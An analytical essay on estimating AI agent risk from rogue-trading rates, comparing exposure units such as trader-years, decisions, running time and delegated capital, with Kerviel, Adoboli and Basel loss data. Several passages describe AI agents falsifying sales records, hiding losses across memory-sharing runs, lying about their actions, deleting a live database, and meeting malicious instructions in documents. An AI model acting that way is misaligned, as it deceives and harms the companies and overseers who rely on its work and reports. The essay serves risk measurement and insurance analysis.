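# Choosing exposure denominators to turn rogue trading rates into AI agent risk estimates

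## How a count of rogue traders becomes an estimate for AI agents

A rogue trader is an employee of a bank or trading firm who runs up large losses through unauthorised trades. Typically, the trader hides a loss, places new trades to try to win the money back, loses again and has more to hide. Toshihide Iguchi, a bond dealer at the New York branch of Japan's Daiwa Bank, began with a loss of $200,000 in 1984. According to GlobalCapital's *Old Money*, he then lost an average of $400,000 per working day for 11 years, or $1.1 billion in all. Nick Leeson's hidden losses of about £800 million bankrupted Barings, a British bank, in 1995. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale revealed that Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader, had lost over $7 billion. In *The Return of the Rogue* (2009), the legal scholar Krawiec classes rogue trading with terrorism and natural disasters as a low-frequency,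 high-impact risk for banks, quite separate from everyday slips such as mistyped orders. Only a handful of known losses exceed a billion dollars, so any rate must be based on very few cases.

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that takes a goal in ordinary language, makes a plan and acts through software tools with little or no human approval. In an essay reprinted by the publisher O'Reilly, McCallum coined the name "Rogue Operator Threat" for what such a program has in common with Leeson: a company lets it act alone, checks on it too seldom and learns of the damage late. McCallum's example is an agent that writes false records of sales orders, which nobody questions until an investor's due diligence or a budget review forces someone to compare them with reality. The remedies also come from trading. Firms make traders take time off because a hidden scheme may surface when the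 trader is not there to maintain it, and a company could likewise purge an agent's memory at intervals or swap in a fresh agent. McCallum sees scope as the main difference. Agents will work across many industries, not just in investment banks as rogue traders do, so they may cause more problems in total and put more money at risk.

That last claim is about quantity, but McCallum gives no number, and nobody appears to have published an estimate that makes the conversion. Other comparisons are qualitative too. In *Treat AI models as would-be hackers, says quant*, Alexander Sokol, founder of the risk technology company CompatibL, urges banks to watch advanced models as closely as they watch for rogue traders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a model whose goals differ from what its developers or deployers intended can pose the same risk inside a government agency as a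 human insider.

Two pages on a website with no named author come closer, though neither is strong evidence. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Fidelity Insurance* treats the price of insurance against dishonest employees, 0.3% to 2% of the sum insured per year, as a market price for betrayal by a delegate, but never applies it to AI. The framework's *Probability Priors* gives figures for AI, including a 15% probability of deliberate misbehaviour for agentic systems. The site labels that figure speculative and does not derive it from data on humans. It also gives no unit of exposure, so a reader cannot tell whether the figure means 15% of tasks or 15% of systems.

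### The calculation, step by step

The conversion needs three lines of arithmetic:

human rate = human events ÷ human exposure

expected AI events = human rate × AI exposure × adjustment factors

expected loss = frequency × severity

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, measured in a unit such as years, dollars or decisions, and it is the denominator of the rate. If the unit is the trader-year, meaning one trader employed for one year, the first step is to divide the number of rogue traders by all the trader-years in which a case could have arisen, including those of honest traders. Both figures must cover the same firms over the same period.

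The second line needs AI exposure in the same unit. The counterpart of a trader-year is an agent-year, which is one instance of an agent operating for one year. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own task and context. A thousand copies that each run for just under nine hours add up to one agent-year, as does a single copy running all year, but the two may not present the same risk. An adjustment factor is a number that accounts for a difference between traders and agents, such as speed. An analyst who leaves these factors out sets them all to 1, and so assumes that a unit of agent exposure is exactly as dangerous as a unit of trader exposure.

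In the third line, frequency is how often a harmful event happens, and severity is how much is lost when it does. Either can change without the other. An agent that controls $10,000 and cannot borrow may go rogue as often as a trader at a large bank, but it cannot lose a billion dollars of its owner's money.

Insurers have published a similar calculation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calculates a premium for AI agents as severity × probability × usage, multiplied by terms for the system's design, the sector and the chance that one cause produces losses at many policyholders together. They consider severity easier to estimate because much of it carries over from comparable incidents without AI. For example, a chatbot that leaks data or gives bad financial advice exposes a firm to much the same costs as an employee who does so. Probability per unit of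 exposure is harder. Until claims data mature, they would estimate it from performance evaluations, which record how often a system fails in simulated deployments. They also warn that tables of past losses will go out of date quickly. On this reasoning, the human record is a better guide to the cost of a rogue event than to its frequency, but the rogue-trader conversion uses it to estimate both.

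Insurers have not settled on a denominator either. Trout and colleagues call company size and revenue crude measures of exposure and would prefer to measure AI use directly, such as by the number of calls to a model or the volume of text it processes. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) treats each action, such as a refund, a payment or a database change, as the unit of exposure and prices it before the agent may carry it out.

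### What the formula assumes

Multiplying a rate by an exposure makes sense only under the proportionality assumption that doubling the exposure doubles the expected number of events. Ten traders employed for one year must carry the same risk as one trader employed for ten years. McCallum's expectation that agents will cause more trouble because more companies will use them relies on a loose version of this assumption. So does political scientist Scott Sagan's remark in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* that insider threats are improbable on any one day but highly probable over time.

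The choice of exposure unit changes what we assume about risk. If two traders each work for a year and one makes twice as many decisions, they carry equal risk if risk is proportional to time, but the busier trader carries twice as much if it is proportional to decisions. Both assumptions can hold only where everyone works at the same pace. The difference may be modest among human traders, and we could hardly distinguish the two assumptions from a handful of cases. But AI agents can work at a pace far outside the human range, so the choice of unit can largely determine their estimated risk.

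An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference is. Suppose there is one rogue event in 10,000 trader-years and each trader makes 25,000 decisions a year. The same record is then one event in 250 million decisions. The example also assumes that an agent makes 2.5 million decisions a year, that every adjustment factor is 1, and that each event has a severity of $1 billion.

| | Denominator: years | Denominator: decisions |
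|---|---|---|
| Human rate | 1 event per 10,000 trader-years | 1 event per 250 million decisions |
| Exposure of one agent in a year | 1 agent-year | 2.5 million decisions |
| Expected frequency | 1 event per 10,000 agent-years | 1 event per 100 agent-years |
| Expected events in a fleet of 1,000 agents | 0.1 a year | 10 a year |
| Expected loss per agent-year | $100,000 | $10 million |

A company with that fleet would expect one event a decade according to the first column and nearly one a month according to the second. The arithmetic in both columns is correct, and both start from the same human case.

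The two estimates differ because an agent makes more decisions per year than a trader does. If N is the number of human events, the estimate by years is N × (agent-years ÷ trader-years), and the estimate by decisions is N × (agent decisions ÷ trader decisions). Dividing the second by the first cancels N and leaves the number of decisions per agent-year divided by the number per trader-year, here 2.5 million ÷ 25,000, or 100. Finding ten more rogue traders would raise both estimates without changing their ratio. Better data on rogue traders therefore cannot settle which denominator to use. That choice requires an argument about what creates the opportunity for harm.

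The gap also depends heavily on the agents in question. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports on 3,505 agents that traded real cryptocurrency for their users over 21 days and made 7.5 million invocations, or calls to the underlying model. This is about 37,000 invocations per agent-year. If each invocation counts as a decision, these agents make about 1.5 times as many decisions a year as the invented trader. The rate per decision then gives one event in about 6,700 agent-years, close to the one in 10,000 given by the other method. However, an invocation may not be equivalent to a trader's decision, since a call to a model need not end in a trade.

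Three weeks without a rogue trading event in the same fleet would prove little. The fleet accumulates about 200 agent-years in that time. At the invented human rate, the expected number of events is 0.02 if exposure is measured in years and 0.03 if it is measured in decisions, so a clean record would be almost equally likely under either measure. Simulated tests have the same problem, because an evaluation would need to cover hundreds of millions of decisions to be expected to produce an event as rare as one in 250 million.

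### Why raw counts will not do

Counts of rogue traders and AI incidents can't be compared meaningfully without accounting for exposure, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) define in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* as "the opportunity for harm to occur". They explain that a raw count reflects how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely the systems are used and how often harm follows per unit of exposure. For example, they estimate that when US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the conversations in which it encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. All conversations in which users sought this support rose from about 4 million to about 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%, even though the count alone would suggest that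 the technology was growing more dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues keep the denominator explicit by putting every monitoring question in the form "among S that O, how many R per T?" S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity that exposes it to harm, R the risk event and T the period. For rogue trading, one could ask "among traders who may commit a bank's money, how many run up a hidden loss of over a billion dollars per year?" or "among orders that traders place with a bank's money, how many lead to such a loss per year?" Subjects can be people, systems, conversations or deployments, and several questions about the same harm can be valid. The framework therefore does not determine which column of the table above to use, but it does require an analyst to state which one is in use.

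The main safeguard in Mengesha and colleagues' framework is to compare one period with the next, so that a stable reporting bias largely cancels out. This helps less with the rogue-trader conversion, which compares two populations, because there is no reason to think that banks and the users of AI agents report their failures alike. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is also weak on intentional harm, since attackers disclose nothing and failed attacks go unreported. Two of their worked cases, on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, end without a classification. They also tell analysts to abstain when experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude. In the invented example, the choice of denominator alone changes the estimate by exactly two orders of magnitude, before any uncertainty in the data is considered.

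Some fields have good denominators. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the monitoring framework, uses self-driving cars as its example. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions, and state records show the miles driven, so an analyst can compute collisions per mile. For deepfake fraud, the study had no direct measure of exposure, so it used the number of stars, a mark of popularity, that programmers had given to deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI agents are currently closer to the deepfake case, at least for outsiders who cannot see model providers' usage records.

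Growing lists of agent failures can look like a source of failure rates. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026. Of these, 184 (38%) involved actual harm to a person or organization, as when a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025. The rest describe demonstrations of possible harm, or attempts and near misses that did no damage.

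The 38% is very weak evidence of how dangerous agents are, because its denominator is a number of records. The figure depends mostly on how the events came to light. Actual harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 vulnerability reports and research demonstrations. If researchers and vendors had published twice as many reports and demonstrations of the same kind, the share would have dropped to about 24% with no change in any agent's behaviour. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to estimate failure rates. Their registry has no figures for deployed agents or the tasks they ran, people seldom report a safeguard that worked, and a single record can cover either one deletion or an attack with thousands of victims.

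### Cases that nobody detects

The list of rogue traders is also incomplete. Iguchi's case came to light through a confession, and until then Daiwa's records would have shown 11 uneventful trader-years. A trader who hid a loss, won the money back and stopped would not appear on any list. Krawiec notes that the market turmoil of 2007 and 2008 exposed unauthorised positions at many institutions, which suggests that the count for any one year partly reflects how rough the markets were. Undetected cases put the true human rate above the recorded one by the same factor under every denominator. If only half of all cases surface, the estimates in the example become one event per 5,000 agent-years and one per 50, still a factor of 100 apart. Applying the human rate to AI agents adds a separate bias, because the share of cases detected may differ. Suppose banks find half of their rogue traders and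 companies find a tenth of their rogue agents. The true number of agent events would then be twice what the recorded human rate predicts, but the number detected would be a fifth of it, and a company that checked the forecast against its own incident log would conclude that the forecast was too high. The bias could also run the other way if rogue agents are easier to detect than rogue traders. Agents can leave detailed logs of every tool they use, which Trout and colleagues want insurers to require, and McCallum points out that people noticed the deleted emails and wiped databases of the early cases at once. But Sokol warns that agentic models can hide what they do and lie about it. No measured detection rate is available for either group, so an estimate should state whether it forecasts all rogue events or only the ones that will come to light.

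## Losses per trader-year

A rate per trader-year requires a count of traders at the kinds of firms where the rogue traders worked. Most of the famous cases can't be matched to such a count. Leeson worked at Barings, Iguchi at Daiwa, and Yasuo Hamanaka, who lost $2.6 billion in copper, at the Japanese trading house Sumitomo. Nobody appears to have published a headcount for all firms of those kinds. But the analytics firm Coalition, now Crisil Coalition Greenwich, has tracked staff numbers at the largest investment banks since about 2009. A matched rate can therefore cover the twelve banks it tracks, if rogue traders who worked elsewhere are left out.

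### Two cases at twelve banks

CRISIL Coalition's *Coalition IB Index* (2020) covers five American banks (JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Bank of America) and seven European ones (UBS, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, Société Générale, BNP Paribas, Barclays and HSBC). From 2007 to 2025, two clear cases of unauthorised trading at these banks each cost more than $1 billion. They were Kerviel's at Société Générale, which came to light in January 2008, and Kweku Adoboli's at UBS in London. UBS discovered Adoboli's unauthorised positions on 14 September 2011 and lost $2.3 billion closing them, according to the *Final Notice* (2012) in which the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, fined the bank £29.7 million.

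Several other losses at these banks were as large but do not belong in the count. McGraw Hill's *Some Major Derivatives Losses* attributes the Société Générale and UBS losses to unauthorised trading, but attributes those at Morgan Stanley in 2008 and JPMorgan in 2012 to credit derivatives. In 2021 several of the banks lost money when a client, the investment firm Archegos, collapsed. This reduced the twelve banks' equities revenue for the year by $6.7 billion, but lending to such clients was authorised.

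Credit Suisse is a borderline case. In February 2008 it announced that a small number of traders had mismarked positions (recorded them at the wrong value), and it wrote down its revenue. Finextra's *FSA fines Credit Suisse £5.6 million for systems and controls failings* puts the write-down at $2.65 billion, and the FSA notice on the case puts it at about $2.85 billion. Mismarking can hide a loss just as a fictitious trade can, but much of the write-down may reflect a market fall that would have cost the bank money anyway. The main estimate below leaves the case out, and a variant includes it.

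### Rebuilding the staff-years

Coalition counts front-office staff who bring in revenue, including traders, salespeople, researchers and the bankers who advise on mergers or underwrite securities. It excludes back-office staff, contractors and trainees on rotation. A staff-year is one year of employment for one of the counted staff, so it is a broader unit than a trader-year.

No single publication covers the whole period, so the series combines several. Bloomberg (2018) gives 66,800 staff for 2010, and International Business Times gives 69,100 for 2011 and 54,800 for 2016. CRISIL Coalition has first-quarter figures for every year from 2014 to 2020. Coalition Greenwich's *Coalition Index for Investment Banking* (2022) gives 50,100 for 2021, and S&P Global (2023) reports how much each division shrank in 2022. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *In The News* gives 51,000 for mid-2025, about the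 same as a year earlier.

| Years | Staff in each year | Staff-years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | 66,800 | 200,400 | Assumed equal to 2010 |
| 2010–2011 | 66,800, then 69,100 | 135,900 | Published |
| 2012–2013 | 65,300, then 61,500 | 126,800 | Interpolated |
| 2014–2020 | 57,700, falling to 49,000 | 374,000 | Published |
| 2021–2022 | 50,100, then 49,000 | 99,100 | Published, then derived from changes by division |
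| 2023 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Interpolated |
| 2024–2025 | 51,000 | 102,000 | Published |
| Total | | 1,088,200 | |

The first row is the weakest. As a partial check, *Wall Street employment falls for fourth straight year* (Starkman, 2015) reports 60,800 staff in 2009 and 51,600 in 2014 for a smaller group of ten banks. If the twelve banks shrank at the same pace, they had between 66,000 and 68,000 staff in 2009, close to the assumed figure. Staffing may have been higher before the financial crisis, but if it was a fifth higher in 2007 and 2008, the total rises by only 2.5%.

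Published headcounts for the same year also differ slightly. For 2019, CRISIL Coalition reports 51,700 in the first quarter, The Trade's *Sell-side headcount declined as revenues reached record highs in 2020* gives 49,400, and Coalition Greenwich's 2022 edition gives 50,300. These differences hardly matter when the numerator is two.

Changes in the group of banks are a more serious problem, because the events and the headcount may then cover different banks. In Reuters' chart *Shrunken headcount*, Royal Bank of Scotland replaces Société Générale for 2012. Starkman's list omits Société Générale, so that headcount is the wrong denominator for Kerviel's case. Coalition Greenwich's *Coalition Index for Investment Banking* (2023) replaces Credit Suisse with Wells Fargo from 2021. Choosing the largest banks also introduces survivorship bias, because a rogue trader who bankrupts a bank, as Leeson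 did, removes it from any later list of the largest.

### The rate and its uncertainty

Two events in 1.09 million staff-years is 1.8 events per million, or one per 540,000 staff-years. The invented example in the previous section used one event per 10,000 trader-years, a rate about 54 times higher.

With only two events, chance could easily have produced a very different count. This uncertainty is usually expressed as an exact Poisson interval, which assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate. A count of two or fewer would have a 2.5% probability if the expected number over the period were 7.22, and a count of two or more would have the same probability if it were 0.24. Dividing these limits by 1.09 million staff-years gives a 95% interval of 0.2 to 6.6 events per million staff-years, with the upper limit about 30 times the lower one.

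The table below changes one choice at a time.

| Version | Events | Staff-years (millions) | Events per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All front-office staff, 2007–2025, losses over $1 billion | 2 | 1.09 | 1.8 | 0.2–6.6 |
| Without advisory and underwriting staff | 2 | 0.74 | 2.7 | 0.3–9.8 |
| Traders only, if they are half of the remaining staff | 2 | 0.37 | 5.4 | 0.7–20 |
| Credit Suisse 2008 included | 3 | 1.09 | 2.8 | 0.6–8.1 |
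| Losses over $5 billion only | 1 | 1.09 | 0.9 | 0.02–5.1 |
| 1997–2025 | 2 | 1.76 | 1.1 | 0.1–4.1 |
| 2010–2025 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 0.03–6.3 |
| 2012–2025 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0–4.9 |

Removing advisory and underwriting staff is easy to justify, since they do not trade the bank's money. They made up 30% of the total in 2011 and about a third in 2024, when S&P Global (2024) counted 17,400 of them. Press reports can be unclear about this, as when Bloomberg describes its total as jobs in "trading, sales and research", although a third of those people were advisers and underwriters.

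Salespeople and researchers are harder to remove, because Coalition's published figures do not separate them from traders. McGeever's headline, *More fixed income business but 7 percent fewer traders at big banks*, refers to traders, but the 2016 count of 17,479 people includes sales and research staff. The table's assumption that half of those 17,479 people trade is a guess. If only a third do, the rate is about 8 per million trader-years.

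Lowering the threshold to $100 million adds at least one case, Matthew Taylor, who lost Goldman Sachs $118 million in 2007, and raises the rate to at least 2.8 per million. Smaller losses attract less attention, so this count is more likely to be incomplete. The estimate that starts in 1997 assumes ten more years at the 2010 staffing level and no further event at the twelve banks. Starting in 2007 gives a higher rate partly because the first case surfaced soon afterwards.

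All the intervals in the table overlap, so the data cannot show that banks have become safer since 2011. The years 2007 to 2011 contain 31% of the staff-years, so if the rate had been constant, two events would both have fallen in those years about one time in ten. The second case happened even though UBS had reviewed its own defences in July 2008 because of Kerviel. According to the FSA notice, that review found no weakness that a rogue trader could exploit over a long period.

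The two cases together cost about $9.5 billion, or $8,700 per staff-year using the same denominator. For comparison, revenue per front-office employee was about $4.2 million in 2021, based on Coalition Greenwich's figures. Kerviel's case accounts for three quarters of the $9.5 billion, so the average loss depends even more on one case than the frequency does.

### A rate with a known denominator

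Misconduct by financial advisers is much easier to measure, because US advisers must register to work and the public register also records customer disputes, dismissals and penalties. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used register data from 2005 to 2015. It found that about 0.6% of advisers received a new misconduct disclosure in a given year, and about 7% had one on their record.

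A rate of 0.6% a year is 6,000 per million adviser-years, about 3,300 times the rate of billion-dollar rogue trading. The adviser study includes events as ordinary as a settled complaint from one customer, while the bank count includes only losses of $1 billion or more, so the ratio does not show that advisers are less honest than bank staff by that factor. An analyst therefore needs to decide which AI events to forecast before choosing a human rate. The adviser rate fits better for an agent that sells a customer an unsuitable product, and the rogue-trader rate fits better for an agent that hides a loss large enough to threaten a bank.

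Egan, Matvos and Seru found that advisers with past misconduct were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct again. The misconduct rate per adviser-year therefore depends on the mix of high-risk and low-risk advisers. Two cases are too few to estimate how unevenly the risk of rogue trading is spread across bank staff.

### What counts as an agent-year

An analyst who applies any of these rates to AI has to decide what takes the place of one employee, and the count varies enormously with that choice. Suppose a bank deploys an agent system built on one version of a model. An average of 50 instances run at once, around the clock, and each works for ten minutes in a fresh session before it stops. The table shows six ways to count a year of this activity, with the rate of 1.8 per million applied to each.

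| One "trader-year" is taken to be | Number in a year | Expected events |
|---|---|---|
| One model version in use for a year | 1 | 1 in 560,000 years |
| One deployment in use for a year | 1 | 1 in 560,000 years |
| 8,760 hours of instance running time | 50 | 1 in 11,000 years |
| 2,000 hours of instance running time | 219 | 1 in 2,500 years |
| One human worker's yearly output, if agents work ten times as fast | 2,190 | 1 in 250 years |
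| One session | 2.6 million | Nearly 5 a year |

Counting model versions or deployments ignores scale, since a deployment with 50 instances gets the same estimate as one with 50,000. This could make sense only if all instances always failed together, which is a question about shared models rather than time. Counting sessions treats ten minutes of work as a year of employment, so an engineer who halved the length of each session would double the estimate without changing the work. The human-equivalent worker is a more reasonable unit, but it already includes an assumption about speed, so a separate speed adjustment would count speed twice.

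Running time is the best starting point because it can be read from logs and does not change when someone splits the same work into shorter pieces. An agent-year here means 8,760 hours of running time, summed over all instances. Each instance's running time lasts from the start of its run to the end, including time spent waiting for a tool or a reply. Time an instance spends switched off between tasks does not count. Other conventions are possible, but analysts have to state which one they use, because an agent that runs for one minute an hour accumulates 60 times as much exposure if the time between runs also counts.

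A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so an agent-year contains about 4.4 times as many working hours as a trader-year. For a trader who works 3,000 hours a year, the factor is 2.9. Multiplying the human rate by this factor is right if the danger comes from time at the desk, when a person can place and hide trades.

There are two reasons to hesitate before applying the full factor of 4.4. First, some of the risk depends on calendar time rather than hours worked, because a trader's open positions can lose money overnight and monthly checks of the books happen on the same schedule however long anyone works. Second, market hours can limit how long an agent trades. The main session of the New York Stock Exchange lasts six and a half hours on about 250 days, or roughly 1,600 hours a year, so an agent confined to it has no more trading time than a person. An agent that trades cryptocurrency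 or approves payments can act at any hour. A factor between 1 and 4.4 is therefore defensible, but it adjusts only for hours, not for how much an agent does in each one.

Even without this factor, the human rate is so low that it will take a long time to find out whether agents match it. Showing with 95% confidence that agents cause billion-dollar losses no more often than bank staff do would require about 1.6 million agent-years without such a loss. A fleet of 50,000 agents running continuously would take more than 30 years to accumulate that many.

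### When the danger builds up over time

A rate per year gives every year equal weight, but the risk that a trader goes rogue probably changes over a career. Hamanaka, like Iguchi, began by hiding a small loss and trying to win it back, as GlobalCapital recounts. Experience can also help a trader hide positions. Kerviel had worked in Société Générale's middle office, which processes and checks trades, and *Rogue trader costs SG €4.9 billion*, a Risk.net report, links that background to how easily his positions stayed hidden through 2007 and into 2008.

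Adoboli's case shows how much sustained work concealment can take, since each step depended on remembering the previous ones. The *Final Notice* (2015) from the FCA, the FSA's successor, dates Adoboli's approval to work at UBS from November 2007, almost four years before the arrest. The FSA's findings concentrate on the last three and a half months, when Adoboli booked fictitious trades that appeared to offset the real positions, entered genuine trades late and gave colleagues explanations when records failed to match. The July balance-sheet check found a discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs. UBS formally asked for an explanation on 24 August, and Adoboli cleared the discrepancy on 31 August. Also in August, Adoboli asked the bank's controllers to suspend $1.6 billion of profits and losses from the reported results.

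An agent that runs for ten minutes and then loses its context cannot do this. We can use a simple model to see how much that could matter. In this model, the hazard, meaning the chance of an event per unit of time, is *at*, where *t* is the time since the agent began and *a* is a constant. The expected number of events over a period *T* is then *aT*²/2. If we divide the same period into *n* runs that each start afresh, each run contributes *a*(*T*/*n*)²/2, for a total of *aT*²/(2*n*). Dividing one agent-year into ten-minute runs makes *n* equal to 52,560, so the expected number of events falls by a factor of 52,560 for the same running time. If the hazard were constant, dividing the year would make no difference.

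The linear rise in hazard is an assumption, and two cases are too few to establish the true shape. But if the hazard starts low and builds up in any way, risk is not proportional to total running time, and many short runs are safer than one long run of the same total length. The trader-year rate therefore probably overstates the risk of a slowly growing, hidden loss for agents without memory.

A loss rate per trader-year may also miss other risks entirely. A coding agent can delete a database within minutes of starting, with no earlier loss to hide. An agent may encounter a malicious instruction in the first document it opens. Such hazards arise at the start of a run or from a particular action, so dividing a year into more runs could increase them. Their rate has to be estimated from evidence about agents, because the rogue-trader record contains no information about these hazards.

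Persistent memory makes an agent more like a human trader. Suppose all the runs manage the same trading account, and each ends by writing notes that the next one reads. If one run hides a loss and records how, the next can continue the concealment, and the chain of runs then resembles one career rather than thousands of separate ones. The relevant length of time is how long the memory lasts, even if no run exceeds ten minutes.

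Purging the agent's memory, as McCallum suggests, breaks the chain only if the purge removes everything that carries the scheme forward. A false entry in the company's accounts remains after the agent's notes are deleted, and a new instance that relies on the entry may add to the loss without intending to hide it. For a fleet of this kind, an estimate in agent-years should also state how long each chain of memory lasts and whether successive runs share an account. A thousand agent-years made up of year-long chains is the closest match to a thousand trader-years, while the bank data contain no human counterpart to the same total made up of isolated ten-minute runs.

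## Losses per unit of delegated capital

Two agents can each run for a year, one with authority to spend €100 and the other €100 million. A rate per agent-year gives them equal weight, although the second can lose far more. One remedy is to divide by delegated capital, which is the money or positions that a person or an agent has authority to commit. The resulting rate is the number of events, or the euros lost, per year for each €1 million of authority.

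"Capital" can refer to several amounts, and in a rogue-trading case two of them can differ by a factor of hundreds.

| Amount | At a bank | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Everything the bank owns or is owed | Assets of the company that deploys the agent |
| Income | What the bank, or one trader, earns in a year | Revenue of that company, or of the agent's own work |
| Authorised limit | The largest position that a desk or a trader may hold | The agent's spending authority |
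| Position built | What the trader really bought or sold | What the agent commits through all the accounts and credentials it can reach |

Strictly, only the authorised limit is delegated capital. Assets and income measure the size of the firm. The position the trader built is closest to the money at risk, but in a rogue-trading case only the trader knows its size until the scheme collapses.

### How Kerviel escaped the limit

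Kerviel's desk of eight people shared a €125 million limit on its net position (purchases minus sales), according to *Mission Green* (2008), the report of Société Générale's own inquiry. Kerviel bet on stock indices through futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, and entered fictitious trades that appeared to offset the bets. The desk's manager compared the recorded net position with the limit, but the fictitious trades cancelled out the bets in that figure. By 18 January 2008 the real position was €49 billion, 392 times the limit.

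The inquiry found no hidden position above €135 million in 2005 or 2006. The hidden positions grew to €28 billion by the end of June 2007. Kerviel closed them in August, then built a new position of €30 billion by the end of October. That month, the bank's risk department reported that his overnight positions in three shares had put the desk €10 million over its limit. The hidden position was close to 3,000 times the size of that breach. On its web page *Kerviel case*, Société Générale also calls the recorded overruns tiny compared with the hidden exposure. The bank had an interest in saying so, because a labour court had treated the overruns as evidence that the bank knew of the misconduct, but the inquiry's figures support the claim.

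Even the €125 million is a doubtful measure of what Kerviel had authority to do. France's banking supervisor, the Commission bancaire (2008), reprimanded Société Générale and fined it €4 million over its controls. It noted that the desk had no limit on gross positions, which add purchases and sales together, or on positions that traders opened and closed within a day. The desk often breached the limits it did have, and the bank used them more as warning signals than as binding rules. Société Générale argued that net limits were adequate for tracking market risk. The Commission bancaire replied that net limits do not pick out very large transactions, which commit the bank even if another trade seems to cancel them.

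Dividing by the limit rather than the position changes the estimate by a factor of about 400. Kerviel's final loss was €4.9 billion, which is €39 for each euro of the desk's limit but only €0.10 for each euro of the position. For an agent with authority to spend €10,000, the first ratio implies a loss of about €392,000 from one rogue event, and the second a loss of about €1,000. The agent cannot lose €392,000 if the €10,000 is in a prepaid account without credit, but it could lose more than €10,000 if it also holds the password to the company's main account.

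The ratio of 39 therefore mainly measures how badly the bank's controls failed. According to Mediapart, an appeal court in Versailles similarly held that the faulty controls played an essential role in causing the loss to grow. If the bank had caught Kerviel in 2006, a limit of €125 million would have been a fair guide to the money at risk.

Income is an even less reliable denominator for a single trader, because fraud can inflate it. Kerviel declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, including €25 million from trading on the bank's own account. The inquiry estimated that he really earned about €3 million from that approved activity, and found that part of the declared total came from the concealed positions. Such fraud increases the trader's measured exposure, which makes the loss per euro of income look smaller.

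### What bank supervisors divided by

Supervisors met the same problem when they began to require banks to hold capital against operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. Rogue trading is one such risk. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, proposed a calculation much like the one for AI agents:

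expected loss = exposure indicator × probability of a loss event × loss given an event

The Basel Committee asked banks for their loss records and for possible exposure indicators, which measure the size of a bank's activity in a line of business. These included gross income, assets, number of employees and total pay. *The Quantitative Impact Study for Operational Risk* (2002) describes what 30 banks sent back. Their exposure data, needed for the denominator of a loss rate, were less complete and consistent than their records of individual losses. For 1998 to 2000, the banks reported 16 internal-fraud losses in trading and sales, worth €68.8 million in total. The count is probably too low, because 19 of the 30 banks said their loss data had gaps or could not say how complete the data were.

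The Basel II rules that followed relied heavily on gross income. Under the simplest approach, a bank held capital equal to 15% of its gross income. A second approach used 12% to 18%, depending on the line of business. Banks with advanced systems could use their own models, which combined past losses with imagined scenarios. Gross income is easy to obtain from a bank's accounts, but the Committee later acknowledged that gross income is not sensitive to risk.

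That remark appears in the Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009), the best available evidence on losses per unit of capital. In it, 119 banks reported 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion. The Committee divided the median bank's yearly losses of €20,000 or more by several indicators. The table shows three of these indicators, including Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses.

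| Per €1 billion of | Losses a year, median bank | Range for the middle half of banks | Money lost a year, median bank | Highest regional median ÷ lowest, money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 0.82 | 0.36–1.66 | €155,555 | 29 |
| Tier 1 capital | 18.9 | 6.3–32.5 | €2.9 million | 19 |
| Gross income | 26.6 | 9.7–44.4 | €4.9 million | 11 |

Even within the middle half of banks, the highest loss rate was about five times the lowest under all three indicators, so losses are not simply proportional to any of them. Regions differed more. The median bank in Japan lost €13,750 a year per €1 billion of assets, while the median bank in the group from Brazil and India lost €394,482. Dividing losses by income instead of assets narrows the gap between regions but does not close it.

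Some of the regional difference comes from the kinds of loss banks suffer. In Brazil, many of the losses above €20,000 come from labour lawsuits, which have little to do with how much money a bank's staff control. The Basel Committee calls its indicators "imperfect measures of actual operational risk exposure" and advises caution in interpreting the results.

The rate of 0.82 also covers far more than rogue trading. Internal fraud in trading and sales, the closest category, accounted for about 32 of the 32,564 losses that the banks recorded in an average year, or about 0.1%, and for 1.5% of the money lost. An analyst who multiplied 0.82 by the capital delegated to a fleet of AI agents would mostly be forecasting the agents' equivalent of card fraud, clerical errors and lawsuits.

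The 2008 data also do not give a reliable estimate of severity for the rare large case. Internal fraud in trading and sales cost all the banks together €145.8 million a year, so Kerviel's €4.9 billion loss equals about 34 years of such losses. In the common scenarios that the Basel Committee lists, the banks' own figures for losses from a rogue trader ranged from €1 million to €1.2 billion. The highest figure is about a quarter of what Kerviel lost.

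### Does a hundred times the capital mean a hundred times the events?

A rate per euro relies on the proportionality assumption, and the relation between size and losses can be tested with a more general formula:

log(expected events) = *a* + *β* · log(exposure)

Here *a* sets the overall level, and the scaling exponent *β* determines how quickly events increase with exposure. If *β* is 1, events are proportional to exposure. If *β* is 0.5, events grow with the square root of exposure, so a hundredfold increase in exposure produces ten times the events and a tenth as many events per euro. The rate per euro is constant only when *β* is 1. Otherwise it depends on the amount of capital at which it is measured.

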